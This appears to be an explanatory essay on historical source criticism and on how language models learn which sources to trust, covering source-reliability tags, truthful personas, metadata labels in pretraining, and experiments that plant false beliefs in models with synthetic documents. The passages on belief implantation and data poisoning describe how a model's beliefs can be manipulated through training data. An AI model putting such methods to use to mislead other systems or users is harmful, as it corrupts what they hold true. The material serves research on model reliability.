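If only one witness reports a fact, the historian should attribute it to that witness and not state it as established. In practice, historians often state such facts as settled because nobody contradicts them. This can make a period known from one writer look more certain than the French Revolution, which hundreds of contemporaries described in conflicting ways.

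Historians can also corroborate testimony with other kinds of evidence. *From Reliable Sources*, a modern introduction to historical method by Howell and Prevenier, covers unwritten sources as well as written ones. In a passage quoted in *How Historians Work* (2012), they say historians can trust oral sources only as far as external evidence of another kind, such as archaeology or linguistics, verifies them.

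Historians also judge a claim against what they already know. Langlois and Seignobos note that thousands of people claimed to have seen the devil, while there is no surviving text in which a contemporary claims to have seen Pisistratus, a ruler of ancient Athens. They still accept that Pisistratus existed and reject the devil, whose existence would conflict with established science. The many reports of the devil are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the witnesses had grown up with the same stories about what the devil looked like.

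### Unwitting testimony

A document that fails these tests can still be useful. This is a central point of *The Historian's Craft* by Marc Bloch, a French historian who co-founded the Annales school. *Unintentional Revelations* (Ginzburg, 2016) quotes Bloch's view that the greatest achievement of recent historical research was the growing role of "unintentional evidence". Historians had even learned to read chronicles and memoirs against their authors' intentions. According to *Marc Bloch’s philosophy of history* (2020), Bloch doubted that narratives by contemporaries deserved their privileged place, and he valued ruins, inscriptions and place names as well.

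The British historian Arthur Marwick distinguished witting from unwitting testimony, borrowing the latter phrase from the historian of science Henry Guerlac. *Marwick on Witting and Unwitting Testimony* defines witting testimony as what the author meant to convey or record. Unwitting testimony is what later historians can learn from a document that its author didn't realise it contained, often because everyone at the time took it for granted.

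The same text has a different likelihood ratio for each claim a historian might use it to assess. The Donation of Constantine, a forgery, is worthless as evidence of what Constantine gave away, but it is good evidence that someone centuries later wanted the papacy to have a claim to western lands and expected an imperial decree to persuade people. Its reference to satraps even indicates what the forger did not know about Rome. Similarly, a partisan pamphlet is poor evidence about the party's opponents but good evidence of what the party wanted people to think of them.

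Liars also need a believable setting, so they tend to get ordinary details right. Langlois and Seignobos were willing to rely on facts that an author mentioned in passing and had no reason to change. The American historian Louis Gottschalk gave the example of an advertisement for "A and B Coffee," available from any reliable grocer at an unusually low price. A reader can doubt the price and the availability and still conclude that a brand called A and B Coffee exists.

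Fiction needs more care. A poet who describes golden gates shows that gold and gates existed, but not that anyone had made gates of gold. Novelists may choose unusual people as models or borrow customs from another country. Langlois and Seignobos suggest that before historians use a novel as evidence about its period, they ask how much a similar inference from a modern novel would reveal about life today.

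### Historians, students and fact-checkers

The educational psychologist Sam Wineburg studied whether historians really read this way. In his 1991 study, eight historians and eight high school students thought aloud as they read documents about the Battle of Lexington, where the American Revolutionary War began. The groups were small, but the historians almost always considered who had written a document, while the students did so less than a third of the time.

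One of the documents was an extract from Howard Fast's 1961 novel *April Morning*. While weighing other evidence, a historian noticed that one remembered detail had come from Fast, and discarded it. The historian had remembered the fictional detail, much as Marsh's readers did, but caught the error by habitually asking where information came from. A student who ignored the attribution would have read the novel as just another account of the battle.

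Wineburg and Ziv (2025) write in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* that historians glance at a document and then jump to the bottom to consider its author and date, while many students see it as a container of information, much like a textbook.

An author's name is less help on an unfamiliar website, where the publisher controls everything on the page. In 2017 Wineburg and Sarah McGrew reported how ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judged such sites. The fact-checkers soon left the page and opened new tabs to find out who was behind it, a practice known as lateral reading. They reached sounder conclusions in less time than the historians and students, who tended to stay on the site, where official-looking logos and domain names often misled them.

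One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that had broken away from it. The fact-checkers recognised the Academy as the more reliable source, but many of the historians and most of the students did not. Historians may have been at a disadvantage because they usually work in archives and libraries, where someone else has already done much of the work of establishing provenance.

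Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a one-hour school lesson that applies lateral reading to chatbot answers. Students seem to need it. In a pilot study described by Wineburg and Ziv, some students praised a ChatGPT answer for being detailed and covering everything, even though it cited no sources.

### Language models on historians' tasks

An equivalent of Wineburg's experiment would give a language model several documents about one event, including a piece of fiction, and ask which to trust. The studies below test related skills instead.

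*GenAI vs. Human Fact-Checkers* (2025) asked models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to rate the credibility of information and explain their ratings. The models' agreement with human coders was generally low to moderate. They relied mainly on the level of detail, the quality of references, and a formal, objective tone. Detail also impressed some of the students in the pilot study, and a skilled propagandist can easily supply it. The models are now well out of date, and the experiment doesn't show what a current model would do if it could search for the publisher.

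Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all older than the best models of late 2026. Historians wrote 400 questions about the Chinese imperial examinations, which selected civil servants, along with 10,891 criteria for marking the answers. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, marked the answers, giving points for meeting the criteria and deducting them for faults such as inventing a reference. In a trial on 50 answers, its scores had an average correlation of 0.77 with historians' scores.

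Half the models scored below 15 out of 100 or failed to produce a score on the questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning. The best, Qwen3-235B, scored 28. One group of criteria covered evidentiary reasoning, which means drawing sound conclusions and supporting them with specific historical evidence. Qwen3-235B met 38% of these criteria, more than any other model, and GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode met 21%.

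Gao and colleagues also compared models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students. Leading models scored about 34 on average, historians working from memory scored 29, and historians who could consult references scored 61. A model that has only its parametric knowledge is more fairly compared with the historians working from memory. Giving the models passages from Chinese Wikipedia did not consistently improve their scores, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 27.35 to 25.51 as the number of passages rose from 10 to 100.

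Gao and colleagues found that no model met more than 23% of the criteria for "viewpoint integration", which they define in terms of presenting and connecting the views of modern scholars. They conclude from this that models are bad at resolving conflicting historical records, but a model could integrate scholars' views badly and still be able to tell which of two chronicles deserves more trust.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing Valla's skill of noticing what doesn't belong to a period. It uses historical texts to test how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models were worse at writing a suitable answer than at recognising one, and reasoning models could usually identify the weaknesses in their own answers. Valla had a similar advantage over the forger, since spotting an anachronism is easier than avoiding every one.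 But a text can fit its period perfectly and still be false, so the paper tests only part of the first step.

A model might also pass a test of forgery detection by remembering the answer. Any model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen Valla's arguments about the Donation many times. In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compared five history benchmarks and found that performance collapsed on data cleaned of material models might have seen in training. It also collapsed when tests moved from Western to global history and from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Hutchinson concludes that historical reasoning is beyond current frontier models, but the journal accepted the article in January 2026, so this conclusion cannot cover models released since.

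*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) is also pessimistic. It examines passages from early English books that people and models labelled differently, and concludes that full source criticism is beyond the models. But the paper acknowledges that its close reading uses historical context the models did not receive. The examples are a good reason not to label passages in isolation, but they provide little evidence of how a model would judge a source given the whole book and its background.

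Informal tests have had more favourable results. *The leading AI models are now good historians*, an essay from early 2025, calls GPT-4o and o1 "almost shockingly good" at several core historical skills. Its first case study covers transcription and translation, which a model can do perfectly without judging whether the document is true.

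## Can a model learn from training alone which sources to trust?

Ordinary pretraining does not supply the judgements of reliability that Langlois and Seignobos wanted on every slip of paper. Nobody tells the model that an encyclopedia is right more often than a forum. The model might still work this out, because knowing what is in an encyclopedia helps it predict much other text, while knowing last week's forum rumours helps much less. It would also have to internalise new statements from a reliable source more strongly than rumours.

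Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in 2023) that a model can learn which sources to trust during ordinary fine-tuning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and they call this form implicit because no part of the training procedure is designed to produce it.

### Invented tags and aliases

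A model already has associations with real sources' names from pretraining, so the researchers invented their sources. Each source was a tag of six random characters, and its statements were definitions linking a meaningless alias to a famous person. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is the alias.

They chose 4,000 famous people, half of them women, and wrote six questions about each, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The questions used the alias in place of the name. They also blurred most dates to a decade or century, because an exact birthday can identify someone almost as well as a name.

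They then fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model that is tiny compared with the best models of late 2026, in two stages. In stage one, the model saw definitions and questions with their answers, always in separate documents. The answers always fitted the definition for aliases with the reliable tag and never fitted it for aliases with the unreliable tag. For example, if xyz had the reliable tag, the model might read in one document that xyz is Cleopatra and in another that xyz was a queen. In stage two, the model saw only new definitions, with new people and new aliases.

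| | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable tag | xyz is Cleopatra, and the answers about xyz fit Cleopatra | bgn is Darwin, with no questions |
| Unreliable tag | abc is Socrates, but the answers about abc fit someone else | qwe is Curie, with no questions |

After stage two, the researchers asked about the new aliases. A model that had internalised the definition of qwe would answer "scientist" when asked what qwe did. Over 20 runs, each with fresh tags, aliases and groupings of people, the model's answers matched the new definitions more often when those definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent. It was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, though the model got fewer of those questions right overall.

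The two tags differed only in their record during stage one, so that record must have changed how the model learned in stage two. The change did not help it predict the stage two text, which contained no questions. The model also learned to predict the definitions about equally well under both tags. As with the role-playing models, learning to predict a text did not guarantee internalising it.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the result as abduction, or inference to the best explanation. If a source's statements are repeatedly consistent with the other training text, a good explanation would be that the source is reliable.

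The filtering was far from complete. In stage one, the model did slightly worse on aliases with an unreliable definition than on aliases with no definition. It had learned something from claims that its other training text contradicted, perhaps only because the alias and the name appeared side by side.

### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

The researchers varied the tags' reliability by adding exceptions. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition fitted the answers. The gap between the tags in stage two grew as the tags became more dependable. With tags that were 95% dependable, the model internalised the reliable tag's wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's correct ones. This looks like too much trust in the tags, since the model had also trained on five answers about each alias that showed which definitions were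 wrong.

The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at one billion parameters. General knowledge may explain part of this difference. A model can't detect the clash between a definition naming Socrates and an answer placing him in the UK unless it has learned that he never lived there. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count T5-3B, which has a different architecture, as another replication, but the results in their appendix are mixed. T5-3B showed no sign of the effect in two-stage training on a second set of questions, about films, books and other creative works.

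Larger batch sizes (the number of examples averaged before each training adjustment), by contrast, weakened the effect. It almost disappeared when each adjustment used nearly the whole dataset. Accuracy also fell across the board, so it is hard to tell how batch size affected trust in particular.

The tags made a clear difference only when the person's name came last in the definition. If the alias came after the name, as in "qwerty Cleopatra xyz", the model answered poorly whatever the tag. This fits the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A model may therefore learn little from a good source because of the word order of its sentences.

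The researchers also found the effect in an image-recognition network and, weakly, in a small language model trained from scratch on number puzzles. In the puzzles, definitions stopped making a difference once each alias had enough training questions, because the model could then reach 99% accuracy without the definitions. This is sensible, since testimony is less useful when a model can learn the same information directly.

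### Why might this happen?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, and both could be true.

Each text has a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters so that the model predicts that text better. If the gradients for "xyz is Cleopatra" and "xyz was a queen" point in similar directions, learning one improves the prediction of the other. According to the gradient alignment hypothesis, stage one changes the model so that the gradients for definitions with the reliable tag align with those for the answers that follow from them, while the gradients for definitions with the unreliable tag align less. Learning a new definition with the reliable tag would then also change the model's answers about its alias.

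The researchers measured the angles between gradients before stage two began and found the predicted difference. Earlier work had shown that training in small batches favours parameters at which the gradients of different examples agree, which would explain why large batches weaken the effect. But the measurement is a limited explanation, because when a definition's gradient lines up with the gradients of its questions, a small training step on the definition almost necessarily improves the answers. It doesn't explain why stage one produces the alignment, and the researchers say they don't know whether small batches are responsible.

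In the selective retrieval explanation, the difference arises when the model answers. The model might store definitions with the two tags slightly differently, and learn in stage one to draw on the ones stored as reliable. It would then store new definitions in the way that matches their tag.

The simplest version of this idea, that the model recalls where a claim came from and then discounts it, is probably wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe on the model's internal activity while it processed a question about an alias, to detect which tag had introduced that alias. With the standard word order, the probe did no better than chance, and it could not detect whether the alias had been defined at all. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the probe can detect only information in a simple, linear form, and it did succeed when the alias came before the tag. The researchers still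 find it plausible that the model retrieves only from the reliable store and otherwise gets noise.

If the model discounts claims only as it learns them, it has the same weakness as Hovland and Weiss's students, who no longer used what they knew about a source when giving an opinion. If the model later learned that a source was a fraud, it could not reject that source's old claims, because it would have no record of which claims came from that source.

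One result fits neither explanation well. In stage two, some definitions had a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for names, the model did better on aliases with this new tag than on those with the reliable one, even though an unknown source should presumably earn less trust than one with a perfect record. The researchers could not explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages. Perhaps the model accepts most statements by default and mainly learned in stage one to distrust the unreliable tag.

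The researchers also acknowledge that they used toy data. Real claims don't start with a fixed string identifying their source, and few real sources have a record as consistent as these tags.

### Two news sources that disagree

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with sources that contradicted each other. They fine-tuned GPT-3 175B, a model from 2020, on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Documents attributed to "TechNews" and "BusinessNews" disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unattributed descriptions that agreed with one of the two sources. TechNews's reliability was the share of these descriptions that agreed with TechNews, and BusinessNews's reliability was the share that agreed with BusinessNews. They then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots.

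| Reliability of TechNews | How often the model's answer matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

For each chatbot, one of the two sources was right, so a reader who believed TechNews was right 75% of the time should have given its description a probability of 0.75 and, if forced to choose, picked it every time. The model's 92% is close to always picking TechNews, but the test doesn't show how confident the model was. When TechNews was right half the time, the model had no reason to favour either source, and its 60% may be chance, since results varied by several points from run to run.

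The task was also easy in that the model only had to repeat a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to get the model to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, their early results were inconclusive.

### How could trust extend to unfamiliar sources?

Each of Krasheninnikov's tags came with about 1,000 definitions that the model could check against other text. Most websites contain far fewer checkable claims, so to be useful, a model's estimates of reliability have to extend to sources that rarely appear in its training data.

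Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn which sources to trust by grouping authors. Truthful authors tend to share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and the researchers call such a group a persona. A model that places an unfamiliar author in the truthful group can predict truthful statements from that author even on subjects the author never covers in the training data.

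Researchers tested Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from 2023, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A probe given only the model's internal activity on the question predicted, better than chance, whether the model would answer truthfully. Fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the model's truthfulness on factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on untruthful answers cut it to 10%. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help.

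Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning switched the model to a truthful persona it already had. They also note that the model may have improved just by learning to answer "no", because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. Their results on misconceptions from a different benchmark give this explanation some support, since truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. However, untruthful fine-tuning still lowered the score to 31%.

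An experiment with invented arithmetic tested where personas come from. The researchers trained small models from scratch on equations written by made-up agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so the true answer for 3 and 2 might be 5 and the false answer 1. In one version of the data, two agents were usually right about every operator and a third was usually wrong about all of them. In the other, each agent was right about only two of the four operators, with little overlap between agents.

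The researchers then looked at an additional agent that appeared in training with only three operators and was right about all three. Models trained on the first version predicted that this agent would be right about the fourth operator too. Models trained on the other version predicted that it would be wrong, because the agent it most resembled was wrong about that operator. So personas help when truthful sources resemble one another across subjects, but they can mislead when different sources are reliable on different subjects, as when some friends know music and others know politics.

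Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out what a model gains from tracking truthfulness. Suppose every text makes two claims. With probability ρ both are true, and otherwise both are random. A model that recognises the opening claim as false can then stop expecting the truth in the next one. If there are very many possible answers, this reduces its prediction error on the later claim by an average of

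H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The saving is a full bit when half the texts are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. So a model gains little by spotting falsehoods in a collection that contains few of them. The small networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on such data memorised individual facts quickly, and only later developed an internal signal that separated true texts from false ones. "True" here means the most frequent answer in training, so a widespread myth would count as true.

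Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for clusters of falsehoods in real news articles. Annotators had marked about 2% of event mentions as certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak evidence that unreliable claims cluster, because the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. For example, an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place contains a "false" event.

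Both lines of work explain how a model might recognise an unreliable text while predicting it, but neither tests whether the model then learns less from that text.

### Famous names made almost no difference

Slocum and colleagues did test this in October 2025, with more realistic documents than Krasheninnikov's. They took the synthetic documents that they had used to plant false claims and had another model, Claude, revise them in four ways:

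- replacing the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones
- replacing them with believable invented ones
- removing all affiliations and other marks of credibility
- putting the technical language into layman's terms

Changing the people and institutions had no strong effect, and the model came to believe the planted claims about as much with no authority behind them as with a famous one. Plainer language did lower belief on some tests, especially one in which the model reads a true and a false account and judges which is more likely. Slocum and colleagues point out that the accounts in that test are themselves highly technical, so plainer language may have removed familiar vocabulary as well as the air of authority. The plain versions also tended to be more generic, which makes the cause of the drop hard to isolate.

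The content of the documents mattered more. In another comparison, the researchers started with poor documents that were vague, contradicted the planted story in places and contained leftovers such as "[Name Here]". Belief in the story rose substantially when the researchers made the documents consistent with it, and also when they restated the story more directly. Making the documents look more realistic helped much less.

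The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked directly, the models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy. So they could judge the documents, but either did not do so during training or did so without effect.

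Krasheninnikov and colleagues had seen something similar in a side experiment. They replaced their random tags with "is" and "isn't", words a pretrained model has already learned. The model internalised the "is" statements better than the "isn't" statements when tested on names, but not when tested on facts such as the country where the person lived.

One kind of notice did work, an explicit instruction to pretend. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations that began by telling it to pretend that certain false facts were true. When they removed the instruction, the model did not treat the claims as true. They suggest that training changed how the model played the pretend role and left its ordinary answers unchanged. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents gave only partial protection. The instruction marks a distinction close to Searle's between asserting and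 pretending to assert, but much more plainly than anything in a novel does.

### Consistent errors survive training

Consistency also matters when models learn from scratch. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The data included no authors or tags, so the models had only the solutions to learn from. Krestnikov measured the probability a model gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

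When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, a modest preference for the truth. Smaller models showed no such preference. When the errors came from one false rule applied consistently, models of all four sizes scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, so none preferred the truth. These scores were a little below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, scored about 55% when the errors in the training data were chosen without a pattern the model could learn, and about 43% when there was such a pattern.

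Training filters out some random errors, perhaps because they offer no pattern to learn, but both of Krestnikov's attempts to confirm a mechanism failed. In one exception, models somewhat preferred the truth to a consistent false rule, which corrupted only a single multiplication in each solution.

During training, a model's only evidence of a source's reliability is how well the source agrees with other text. Krasheninnikov's "reliable" tag was reliable in that sense. If a conspiracy theory is common enough in the training data, the sites that promote it will agree with much of that data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that this agreement could easily poison a model. Historians face the same problem when several chronicles share a lost original, but they can investigate how the texts are related.

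### Can both results be right?

Krasheninnikov's models learned more from a source with a good record, while famous names had almost no effect on Slocum's models. Several explanations could reconcile these findings, but all are interpretations because nobody seems to have tested them side by side.

The most likely explanation is that a name inside a document is a poor guide to who wrote it. Anyone can write that Stanford researchers have found something, and people who invent studies often do. A model trained on the web has therefore seen famous names attached to both true and false claims, whereas Krasheninnikov's tags always predicted reliability. His models ignored the tags when they no longer did. If this is right, a label that authors cannot fake, such as the web domain a page came from, should work better than a name in the text.

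Volume may also have hidden a small effect of source credibility. Krasheninnikov's model was trained on each new definition ten times, while Slocum's was trained on 40,000 documents for each planted claim. If a model treats documents as independent evidence, even very weak reports quickly add up. A thousand reports with a likelihood ratio of just 1.01 multiply the odds by about 21,000. The documents were far from independent, since they all came from one story. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so repeating the famous-names test with about 2,000 would show whether credibility matters while belief is still forming. Volume can't be the whole explanation, though, because plainer language lowered some scores even with the full set of documents.

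The subtlety of the names is a less likely explanation, since even blunt warnings at the top of the documents did little to stop models from believing plausible claims. But knowing what a warning means is different from having seen it prove right in training. Slocum's models had no first stage in which documents with the notice turned out to be false, and Krasheninnikov's models needed that kind of experience. A follow-up experiment could first train models on examples where the warnings prove right, then test whether they learn less from new documents that carry the same warnings.

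### Real pretraining

Models learn credibility estimates for real news outlets during training. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studied eight outlets and found that the estimates of vision-language models, which process images as well as text, correlate with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources. The paper also documents cases where the models' estimates are inaccurate, and it treats the website as only one standard, and a contested one.

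It is unclear where such opinions come from. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested one simple explanation by searching several likely pretraining collections and counting how often each source's name appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the models' rankings of the sources. But the test was limited, because the models' actual training data is not public and a single phrase is a crude measure of reputation.

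A model's high rating of an outlet doesn't show that it learned more from that outlet, because it could rate a newspaper far above a gossip site after absorbing the claims of both equally. To test whether a model learns more from reputable sources, researchers would have to place invented facts in web pages from well-regarded and poorly regarded sites, equally often and in the same words, pretrain a model on those pages, and see which facts it states as true. No such test at the scale of real pretraining seems to have appeared by late 2026.

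## Does labelling training documents with their source help?

Common Crawl, the open archive behind most large training collections, records the address of each web page. Developers usually discard the address and train on the text alone, as Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi point out in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025). Very different kinds of writing therefore reach the model in the same form. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) lists the most common domains in DCLM, a large collection already filtered for quality. Wikipedia supplied 0.256% of the documents and fanfiction.net, a site for amateur fiction, supplied 0.148%. Both were among the top five domains.

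The obvious remedy is to restore a source label, such as the web domain, to each document before training. Researchers call this metadata conditioning.

### What a label adds

Without a label, a model has to guess what kind of text it is processing. *Steerable by Design* (2026) sets this out for a collection drawn only from Wikipedia and Reddit:

P(next word | text so far) = the sum, over both sources, of P(next word | text so far, source) × P(source | text so far)

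Suppose "CEO" follows "Tim Cook is the" 60% of the time on Wikipedia and 20% of the time on Reddit, where people also joke about his surname. If a model assigns the two sources equal probability, it should give "CEO" a probability of 40%. If a few chatty sentences earlier in the text raise the probability of Reddit to 90%, the probability of "CEO" falls to 24%. A "Wikipedia" label removes the uncertainty about the source, so the probability of "CEO" becomes 60%.

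The writer of a text can therefore shift the model's estimate of the text's source, but can't change a label the developers add. However, the formula doesn't include whether the statement about Cook is true, so a label could improve a model's predictions without changing what it treats as true.

### Control codes

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on text that began with "control codes" such as Wikipedia, Reviews or Horror. Some documents also began with their full web address. When the researchers gave the model the words "A knife" and the Horror code, it wrote about a scream and a spider. With the Reviews code, it wrote that the knife "does the job well". The model also responded to web addresses that the researchers had invented. When they changed the year in an invented CNN address about a US president meeting the British prime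 minister from 2007 to 2014 and then to 2018, the president in the generated text changed from Bush to Obama to Trump.

Keskar and colleagues also used the model in reverse, ranking the codes by how probable each one made a given sentence. The top three for "Global warming is a lie." were the Reddit forums r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science. Without the full stop, r/conspiracy dropped out of the top three and a forum for simple explanations came first.

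They warn against treating such a ranking as a measure of truth. The model had learned which claims are associated with which sources, and contradictory claims often appear in the same source. The science forum may rank highly for this sentence simply because people argue about it there.

### Useful facts among junk

CTRL was a tool for controlling style, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a label affects how many facts a model stores. They generated biographies of invented people, with details such as birthday, university and employer, and trained small models from scratch on the text. They then estimated each model's capacity, meaning how many bits of this information it stored per parameter.

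In the main experiment, one eighth of the training text was "useful" and described a limited group of people, so that each fact appeared at least 100 times. The rest was "junk" about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared twice. In some runs, the researchers put a special token at the start of every useful text.

| Training text | Appearances of each useful fact | Loss of capacity for useful facts |
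|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | none (the baseline) |
| 7/8 junk | 100 | 20-fold |
| 7/8 junk | 300 | 3-fold |
| 7/8 junk | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| 7/8 junk, useful text labelled | 100 | 2-fold |
| 7/8 junk, useful text labelled | 300 | none |
| 7/8 junk about only 1,000 people | 100 | none |

The models' training included no explanation of what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare adding the token to writing "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can identify knowledge-rich domains on their own and learn more from them.

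This result is impressive, but it isn't about reliability. The researchers invented the useful text and the junk in the same way, so neither was truer than the other. The junk was junk because its facts rarely came up again, and the token marked the text whose facts would. A label would presumably help a model learn from a website that repeated the same false claims hundreds of times just as much as from an encyclopedia.

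### Labels for most of training, then none

In January 2025, Gao and colleagues applied the idea to real web pages, in a method they call MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with a line giving only the domain of its web address, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by a blank line and the text. The model reads this label but is not trained to predict it. For the last 10%, the model trains on documents without labels, while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) continues on its planned schedule.

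The last stage is necessary because people will mostly use the model on text without labels. Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and averaged their scores on ten benchmark tasks. Ordinary training scored 55.7. Labelling every document until the end scored 50.3, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the score fell from 64.8 to 37.2. MeCo scored 56.7. Scattering the unlabelled documents throughout training scored 56.4, so most of the benefit comes from including some unlabelled documents, whenever they appear.

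An experiment with artificial languages suggests that training with labels can hurt a model when it later has only a short piece of unlabelled text to work from. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sequences from 32 related grammars, each defined by five either-or choices. They labelled half the training sequences, and in one version the label revealed three of the five choices. They then gave the models the start of an unlabelled sequence to complete. Given five symbols, the model trained with these labels produced a grammatical sequence 7% of the time, compared with 81% for a model trained without labels. Given ten symbols, the figures were 88% and 83%.

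Probes of internal activity showed that the models trained with detailed labels could not identify the grammar from a very short text. They had less need to learn this skill because the label often indicated the grammar. The same weakness would be a handicap for a model that has to recognise a joke from one quoted sentence. But this extrapolates from toy grammars, and nobody seems to have tested whether MeCo makes models worse at spotting satire.

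An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match MeCo's average of 56.7, which MeCo reached with a third less data. The improvement in average score was smaller at other model sizes, at 0.2 points for 600 million parameters and 0.6 points for both 3 billion and 8 billion. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once. When they repeated the last tenth of an ordinary run on three different sets of documents, the average varied by about 0.1 points, which makes a gain of one point hard to attribute to chance. But repeating only the last tenth probably understates how much two complete runs would differ.

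### Naming a domain in the prompt

A MeCo model still responds to a domain at the start of a prompt after the unlabelled stage. When Gao and colleagues tested one on CommonsenseQA without worked examples, it scored 54.7 with no domain, 60.9 with the trivia site factmonster.com and 53.6 with 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with en.wikipedia.org also made the model's free writing much less toxic.

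The site doesn't have to exist. The researchers made up a suitable address for each benchmark, such as factquizmaster.com, without trying alternatives. The invented addresses raised MeCo's average from 56.7 to 57.2 but barely affected the ordinary model. This is convenient for users, but it also means that a model can give weight to a source with no track record because its name sounds right.

During training, by contrast, the meaning of the name seems not to matter. Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, so that every Wikipedia page had the same string, and the average was still 56.7. Topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels work mainly by grouping similar documents. MeCo models could still be learning which domains to trust, because a model can learn whether to trust a random string,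 as Krasheninnikov's tags showed. But this is less likely to explain the gain, because topic labels worked about as well, and a document's topic is weak evidence of whether its source is reliable.

### Which labels help?

In May 2025, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi tested several kinds of label by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages. They used full web addresses and left one document in ten unlabelled throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, the model trained with addresses matched one trained without labels on 100 billion. Labels giving a rough quality score, or one of 576 combinations of topic and format, did not speed up training.

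The benefit appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples. With them, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 on nine tasks, compared with 46.7 for the ordinary model. Without them, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. This fits Higuchi's finding that models trained with labels need a longer text to work out what kind of text it is. Fan and his co-authors also tried MeCo itself and found no improvement over ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, model and scoring software could explain this.

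*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025) showed that the quality and topic labels had failed because they were too coarse. The quality score had only three levels in this collection, because its makers had already removed the lowest-scoring pages. The researchers replaced it with a two-digit score, and replaced the fixed topics with free-form descriptions written by Llama 3.1 8B. They also tried putting labels after the text, where the model has to predict them from the text.

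| Label | Average score, label before the text | Average score, label after the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, two-digit score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five meaningless tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 | not tested |

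With the two-digit score before the text, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, and with free descriptions it needed 80 billion. The best labels after the text also reduced the tokens needed by about 20%. Combining the address with the two-digit score sped up early learning but didn't improve the final result.

The bottom row of the table casts doubt on the idea that these gains come from knowledge of sources. Five tokens that were identical on every document, and so carried no information about any of them, produced nearly half the improvement of a full web address. The researchers found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the document, so it may have used them to store its own estimate of that quality.

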